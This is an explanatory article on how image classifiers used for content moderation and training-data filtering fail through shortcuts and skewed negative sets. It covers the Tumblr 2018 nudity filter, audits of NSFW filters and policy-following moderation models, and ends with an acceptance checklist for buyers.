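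The two papers report opposite results even on the same collection of online comments. Li and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 61.4% for the generative classifier and 53.3% for ordinary training. Kasa and colleagues report 0 to 37% for generative classifiers and 38 to 45% for ordinary training, depending on the size of the network. Li and colleagues' generative classifier was right on only 79.8% of comments overall, compared with 88 to 90% for Kasa and colleagues' generative models, so it may have gained accuracy on rare groups by losing it on common ones. These findings don't directly contradict the image results, since Kasa and colleagues tested only text and artificial data, but they do mean that a generative classifier needs the same tests for shortcuts as any other.

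### Choosing a remedy and testing it

| Test result | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks most unrelated photographs, even when "default" is the common label | Default detector | Varied negatives labelled "default", then hard negatives |
| Blocks one kind of harmless picture, such as deserts | Shortcut that counts as the target | Many different pictures of that kind as negatives |
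| Misses the target in unusual settings | Reliance on the setting | Retraining the last layer on balanced data, then pairs or reweighting in full training |
| Misses the target when default evidence is also present | Two-sided classifier | Mixed pictures labelled "target", or a last layer without negative weights, as in Stay-Positive |
| Gives confident answers when no label fits | No suitable answer available | Outlier exposure or a separate gate |
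| Does badly on a new source for no clear reason | Unknown shortcut | Comparing the sources and searching for the shortcut before any retraining |

Developers should test any remedy on images not used in the repair. For methods that detect foreign images, Shafaei and colleagues recommend three collections: one of ordinary images, one of foreign images for adjusting the method, and a different collection of foreign images for testing it. With only two collections, a method can learn to recognise the particular foreign images it trained on and look much better than it is. When they tested existing methods this way, the methods had low accuracy on realistic photographs.

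The same rule applies to a nudity filter. If the developer added landscapes from one website, the new test should use landscapes from another website, as well as tools and food, which were not in the added images. If the repair used nudes in forests, the test should include nudes on beaches and in offices. The developer should also rerun the tests that the classifier passed before the repair, including those for other shortcuts.

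## What this means for content moderation and data filtering

Platforms use image classifiers to block uploads, AI companies use them to check generated pictures, and dataset builders use them to remove unwanted images from training data. The same classifier may do all three jobs, but its mistakes harm different people in each.

| Use | Who bears a false alarm | Who bears a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking uploads | The person who posted a harmless picture | Viewers, and anyone shown in the picture without their consent |
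| Checking generated images | The user, who gets a blank image or a refusal | The user, and anyone the picture depicts or reaches |
| Cleaning training data | People and subjects that become rarer in the data | Everyone affected by what the model learned from the image |

A default detector mostly causes false alarms, while a target detector that relies on a narrow cue misses new forms of the target. Users can appeal when moderation wrongly blocks an upload, but no one appeals when a filter wrongly removes an image from a training set.

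### Why most flags can be wrong

If 1% of uploads show the target, and a filter detects 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, only about 32% of the images it flags will show the target. Out of 100,000 uploads, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 targets and 1,980 of the 99,000 other images, for a total of 2,930 flags.

In general, if a share π of uploads shows the target, and the filter flags a share *d* of those and a share *a* of the others, the share of correct flags is

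πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

For 90% of the flags to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

These rates also change when people start posting different pictures. In the second row below, 5% of the harmless uploads are of a kind missing from the negative set, and a default detector flags 60% of these new uploads. In the third row, 20% of the targets take a new form, and a narrow target detector catches only 10% of those.

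| Situation | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags correct | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 950 | 1,980 | 32% | 50 |
| Default detector, unfamiliar harmless pictures | 950 | 4,851 | 16% | 50 |
| Narrow target detector, new form of target | 780 | 1,980 | 28% | 220 |

Moderators would soon notice the default detector's problem, because the number of flags they have to review nearly doubles. The narrow detector's problem is much harder to spot, because the queue gets slightly shorter and the 220 missed pictures are spread among about 97,000 that nobody reviews. A random check of 1,000 unreviewed pictures would find about two of the missed ones.

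### Tumblr's filter of 2018

In December 2018, the blogging platform Tumblr banned most images of real nudity and began to enforce the ban partly with an automated filter. It had warned that there would be mistakes. CNN's *We tested Tumblr's ban on porn. It needs work* (2019) reports that the filter wrongly flagged images of a woman breastfeeding, a fully clothed woman taking selfies and a vase. CNN also posted permitted pictures on a test page. Most had no problems, but the filter flagged a crowd of mannequins and a picture of topless women with a political slogan painted on their bodies, while passing another picture of topless protesters.

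The published explanations are guesses by outsiders. Ethan Zuckerman of MIT told CNN that few pictures of political nudity exist to train on. Reza Zadeh, who runs the computer vision company Matroid, suspected that Tumblr had used too few harmless cartoons (Hart, 2018, *Wired Article Discussing Matroid Detectors*). Both explanations describe gaps in the negative set. Matroid's own filter correctly passed several pictures that Tumblr had reportedly flagged, including a patent drawing of light-up jeans, so those pictures could be classified correctly. The drawing came from a law professor. EFF's *What Tumblr’s Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did* reports that several of the professor's posts about design patents were flagged.

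Some evidence suggests that Tumblr's filter was not a default detector, even though it flagged a vase. Barreto, Von Vacano and Culich report in *Digging into the (Internet) Archive* that experts believe Tumblr used Yahoo's open_nsfw, which gave low scores to abstract pictures in Goh's experiment. If those experts are right, the vase probably had some feature that the filter treated as evidence of nudity, such as a curved outline. Scoring vases of different shapes and colours would test this.

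Examples that users share online can't establish the filter's error rate because nobody knows how many similar pictures it passed. The harm to some groups was still serious. Tumblr had been a refuge for LGBTQ people, and Barreto and colleagues write that it took down massive amounts of their content and lost its main user base. The researchers had members of that community label 100,000 of the archived images to measure the bias.

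Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement* describes the outcome of an investigation by New York City's human rights commission. Tumblr agreed to have an expert check its algorithms for bias and to re-examine about 3,000 successful appeals. These appeals are good evidence about false alarms, but they leave out users who never appealed and prohibited images that the algorithm failed to flag. Tumblr had replaced the 2018 algorithm after a change of owner, so a review of its current algorithms could not explain the original mistakes.

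### An audit of three filters

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) measured how often three freely available filters flag harmless pictures as NSFW ("not safe for work"). NSFW-CNN is a convolutional network that researchers had used to clean a public image collection. CLIP-classifier is a small network that uses CLIP's features. LAION, which publishes huge collections of web images, offered it to users for filtering those collections. CLIP-distance filters the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates by comparing each image's CLIP features with 17 undisclosed concepts.

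The test pictures came from two collections, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and MSCOCO. Each picture showed only women or only men, as judged by human annotators. A control set had 11,685 pictures without people. The table shows the share of pictures that each filter wrongly flagged:

| Filter | No people | Women, GCC | Men, GCC | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
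| CLIP-classifier | 0.01% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 1.1% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The control set works like the earlier test with images from neither class. CLIP-classifier flagged only one of the control pictures, so it is not a default detector. But it flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless GCC pictures of women. Together, these results fit a target detector that relies on a shortcut. A tester who used only landscapes and objects would have rated it the best of the three.

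Leu and colleagues looked for the shortcut by mapping the pixels that contributed most to the wrong flags. CLIP-classifier's maps centred on faces, especially women's. In one picture, the map highlighted a woman's face even though the man beside her was much more exposed. NSFW-CNN's maps highlighted faces, hands and people eating, and CLIP-distance's also highlighted sausages and the holes in doughnuts.

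The maps suggest a cause but don't prove it. Women and men in GCC may also differ in clothing and pose, although most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating or playing sports. Changing only the face or only the clothes in the same photograph would distinguish between these explanations.

The consequences for moderation could be severe. Suppose 1% of pictures of men and 1% of pictures of women showed nudity, and CLIP-classifier detected 95% of those. At its false-alarm rates on GCC, about 59% of its flags on pictures of men would be correct, but only 5% of its flags on pictures of women would be.

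The 95% figure is an assumption, because the audit did not measure how many images the filter wrongly let through. Leu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of reliable test sets and to ethical concerns about downloading and possessing such images. A filter that flagged nothing would have scored perfectly, so auditing false alarms is not enough to test a filter.

### Photographs and generated images

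Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested filters on both harmless and unsafe images. They labelled about 10,000 images, half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The unsafe ones fall into eleven categories, such as sexual content, violence and hate. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of targets that the filter flags). A perfect filter scores 1. For sexual content, the scores included:

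| Filter | Trained on | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Real images | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| NSFW_Detector | Web images | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | No training of its own | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4V | Not stated | 0.87 | 0.83 |

NudeNet and NSFW_Detector did worse on generated images, while MultiHeaded, which had trained on generated images, did better on them. This suggests that the filters learned cues partly specific to their training source. That can't be the whole explanation, because the performance of Stable Diffusion's filter, which compares CLIP features with a list of concepts, dropped as much as NSFW_Detector's. The two halves of the test also differ in content and style.

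Many of the generated images that filters missed showed nudity in an artistic style or were grids of several small pictures. To test this, Qu and colleagues made artistic and grid versions of 17 images that the filters had flagged correctly. Detection generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer. The filters had evidently learned what nudity or violence looks like in ordinary photographs better than the concept itself. The operator has to decide separately whether a painted nude should count as unsafe.

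A single F1 score doesn't show how a filter's errors divide between missed harmful images and wrongly flagged safe ones. On hateful images, a filter called Q16 scored 0.53 and GPT-4V scored 0.42. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. A platform that worries most about misses might prefer GPT-4V despite its lower score. The human labels are also debatable, since the annotators' agreement was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

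Commercial filters still vary widely. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared three of them with human labels on 1,500 generated images. For sexual content, OpenAI's moderation system had 98.2% precision but only 30.4% recall. Amazon's Rekognition had 64.7% precision and 70.7% recall, and Google's ShieldGemma had 10.0% precision and 20.1% recall.

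A system can recognise its target and still have low recall if its threshold is too high. OpenAI's system had an AUC of 0.92, so it usually gave sexual images higher scores than safe ones, and a threshold below the 0.5 used in the test would have caught more of them. ShieldGemma's AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing, so no threshold would have helped much. Giakoumoglou and colleagues say the systems' limitations persist at every threshold, which seems too pessimistic for OpenAI's system on sexual content. Their conclusion is much better supported for harmful stereotypes, where all three systems had an AUC below 0.5.

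Precision in such a test also depends on how common the target is. About one in eight of these images had sexual content, which implies that Rekognition wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. On a platform where only 1% of images are sexual, the same error rates would reduce its precision from 65% to about 12%.

### Do written policies help?

A vision-language model can take a moderation policy as input along with the image, so an operator can in principle change the definition of the target without retraining. In UnsafeBench, GPT-4V's overall score was 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether an image was safe. It rose to 0.68 when the prompt included definitions, and to 0.71 when the prompt also told the model to forget its own definition. *SafeVision* (2025) presents a moderation model that, according to its developers, can handle new categories of harm once someone adds them to the policy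 text.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested whether models really follow such changes. They combined 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 test cases. A policy for medical education might allow a nude photograph that a family policy would block. The main score looks at pairs of cases where the image stays the same but the right decision changes, and counts a pair only if the model gets both decisions right:

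| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7 billion parameters) | 72.1% |

A model that doesn't use the policy gives the same answer both times and scores 0%, while random decisions could score up to 25%. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2, both built specifically for moderation, behaved almost as if the policy were fixed. General models did better, and newer ones may do better still.

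Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on similar pairs, which probably explains much of its lead. On policies from outside its training set, it still had the best pair score (70.4%), but Gemini 3 Flash made more correct decisions overall (78.3% against 69.9%). The labels are also imperfect, because they were made by applying written rules to other models' descriptions of the images. People who judged the images directly agreed with the labels about 89% of the time.

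In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested moderation models by varying both the policy and the image. They edited unsafe images into nearly identical safe ones, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera, and had people label 62 such pairs under five policies. QwenGuard-7B, a specialised moderation model, scored 84.6 on the benchmark that matched its training and 32.8 on this one. A general model of the same size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 48.7. An older version of Llama Guard scored 100 under a policy that allowed everything and 0 under three of the other four, as one would expect from a model that nearly always answers "safe".

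Piao and colleagues also trained their own model on edited pairs, but its score of 49.4 is too close to the general model's 48.7 to count as an improvement with so few images. Their benchmark scores each image separately. The share of pairs in which a model gets both the original and the edited picture right would be more informative, because the two pictures differ only in the target.

Written policies therefore solve part of the problem. If a model follows them, they let an operator define the target, but they don't determine which evidence the model uses to recognise it. A model could apply a medical exception correctly in every test and still rely on white coats to identify medical images. It would then allow pornography with a doctor's costume and block a patient's own photograph of a rash.

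### How filtering errors shape the next model

A filter that wrongly removes images of one group more often than another skews the training set. The GCC pictures in the audit included 4,037 of women and 7,069 of men, all harmless. CLIP-classifier would have removed about 748 of the pictures of women and 47 of the pictures of men, raising the ratio of men's pictures to women's from 1.75 to 2.14. Leu and colleagues warn that models trained on such data can reproduce or amplify the imbalance, though they did not train any models to measure this.

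A default detector would do different damage by removing all kinds of unusual pictures, such as rare objects and unfamiliar art styles. The remaining "safe" pictures would be more uniform. If a developer then used them as the negative set for another filter, that filter would be more likely to become a default detector too, according to the earlier arithmetic on uniform classes.

A detector that relies on a narrow cue leaves unwanted images in the data. The creators of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, used CLIP to mark images as probably safe, unsure or NSFW, and announced that less than 1% were NSFW. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that searches for words such as "nun" and "Latina" still repeatedly returned NSFW images, and concludes that the marks are unreliable for filtering.

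It is hard to tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from the filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites findings that Stable Diffusion, which was trained on data selected with CLIP, underrepresents marginalised groups. The web also underrepresents some groups, so the filter may not be the main cause. The same review cites evidence that filtering with CLIP can make later models more robust, but that a more accurate CLIP model isn't always a better filter.

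The best way to isolate a filter's effect is to train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a filter meant to remove all pictures of children, so that people can't misuse image generators to create abuse material. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of these pictures, so a collection of billions of images could still contain millions of them after filtering.

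The filtering also affected neighbouring concepts. Creţu and colleagues found that it became harder to generate playgrounds from the prompt "playground", or young women from "woman" and "mother". Some of this would happen even with a perfect filter, because many pictures of playgrounds contain children. The loss of young women may be partly due to the filter misclassifying adults who look young. A developer could check this by counting the adults in the removed pictures.

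### An acceptance checklist

A high benchmark score is not enough to choose a filter. Akyon and Temizel (2023), in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, trained six networks on one common nudity dataset, and all of them had F1 scores between 0.978 and 0.991. Before accepting a filter, a buyer or regulator should ask for the following:

1. A written definition of the target, with rulings on borderline cases. Akyon and Temizel found that the label "sexy" includes explicit nudity in one dataset and excludes it in another. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, a vendor's guide to its labels, is a good model because it gives rulings on mannequins, babies and textbook diagrams. It also warns that a high score for a negative label such as "no sexual activity" does not mean the image is clean.
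2. An inventory of the sources, formats, settings and subjects in both training classes, and the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only file properties. If the vendor keeps the training data secret, the tests below matter even more.
3. Detection and false-alarm rates as separate figures, with the number of images behind each, at the threshold the buyer will use. Photographs, drawings and generated images need separate results.
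4. The expected share of correct flags at the buyer's own prevalence, and the number of flags that moderators will have to review each day.
5. Results on at least 3,000 varied pictures that resemble neither class. If the filter flags none of them, its true false-alarm rate on such pictures is probably below 0.1%, since the usual 95% upper limit after zero errors is about 3 divided by the number of pictures.
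6. Results on harmless pictures that resemble the target, with about 200 of each kind. For nudity, these should include breastfeeding, babies, sculptures, mannequins, swimwear and medical images.
7. Detection rates for the target in unusual settings and styles, at small sizes, and next to evidence of the default class, such as a naked person beside a clothed one. If the images are illegal to possess, only a legally authorised body can run this test.
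8. False alarms and misses for different groups of people, using pictures with similar clothing, poses and activities.
9. For a model that reads policies, pairs of cases in which only the policy changes and pairs in which only the target changes. The vendor should report how often the model gets both cases in a pair right.
10. For a dataset filter, the make-up of the data before and after filtering, human checks of random samples from the kept and removed images, and a comparison of small models trained with and without the filter.
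11. A plan for monitoring after purchase. It should cover appeals, random samples of unflagged pictures, and extra samples from just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common. The buyer should repeat the tests after every update and keep some of the test images secret from the vendor, so that nobody can train the filter on them.
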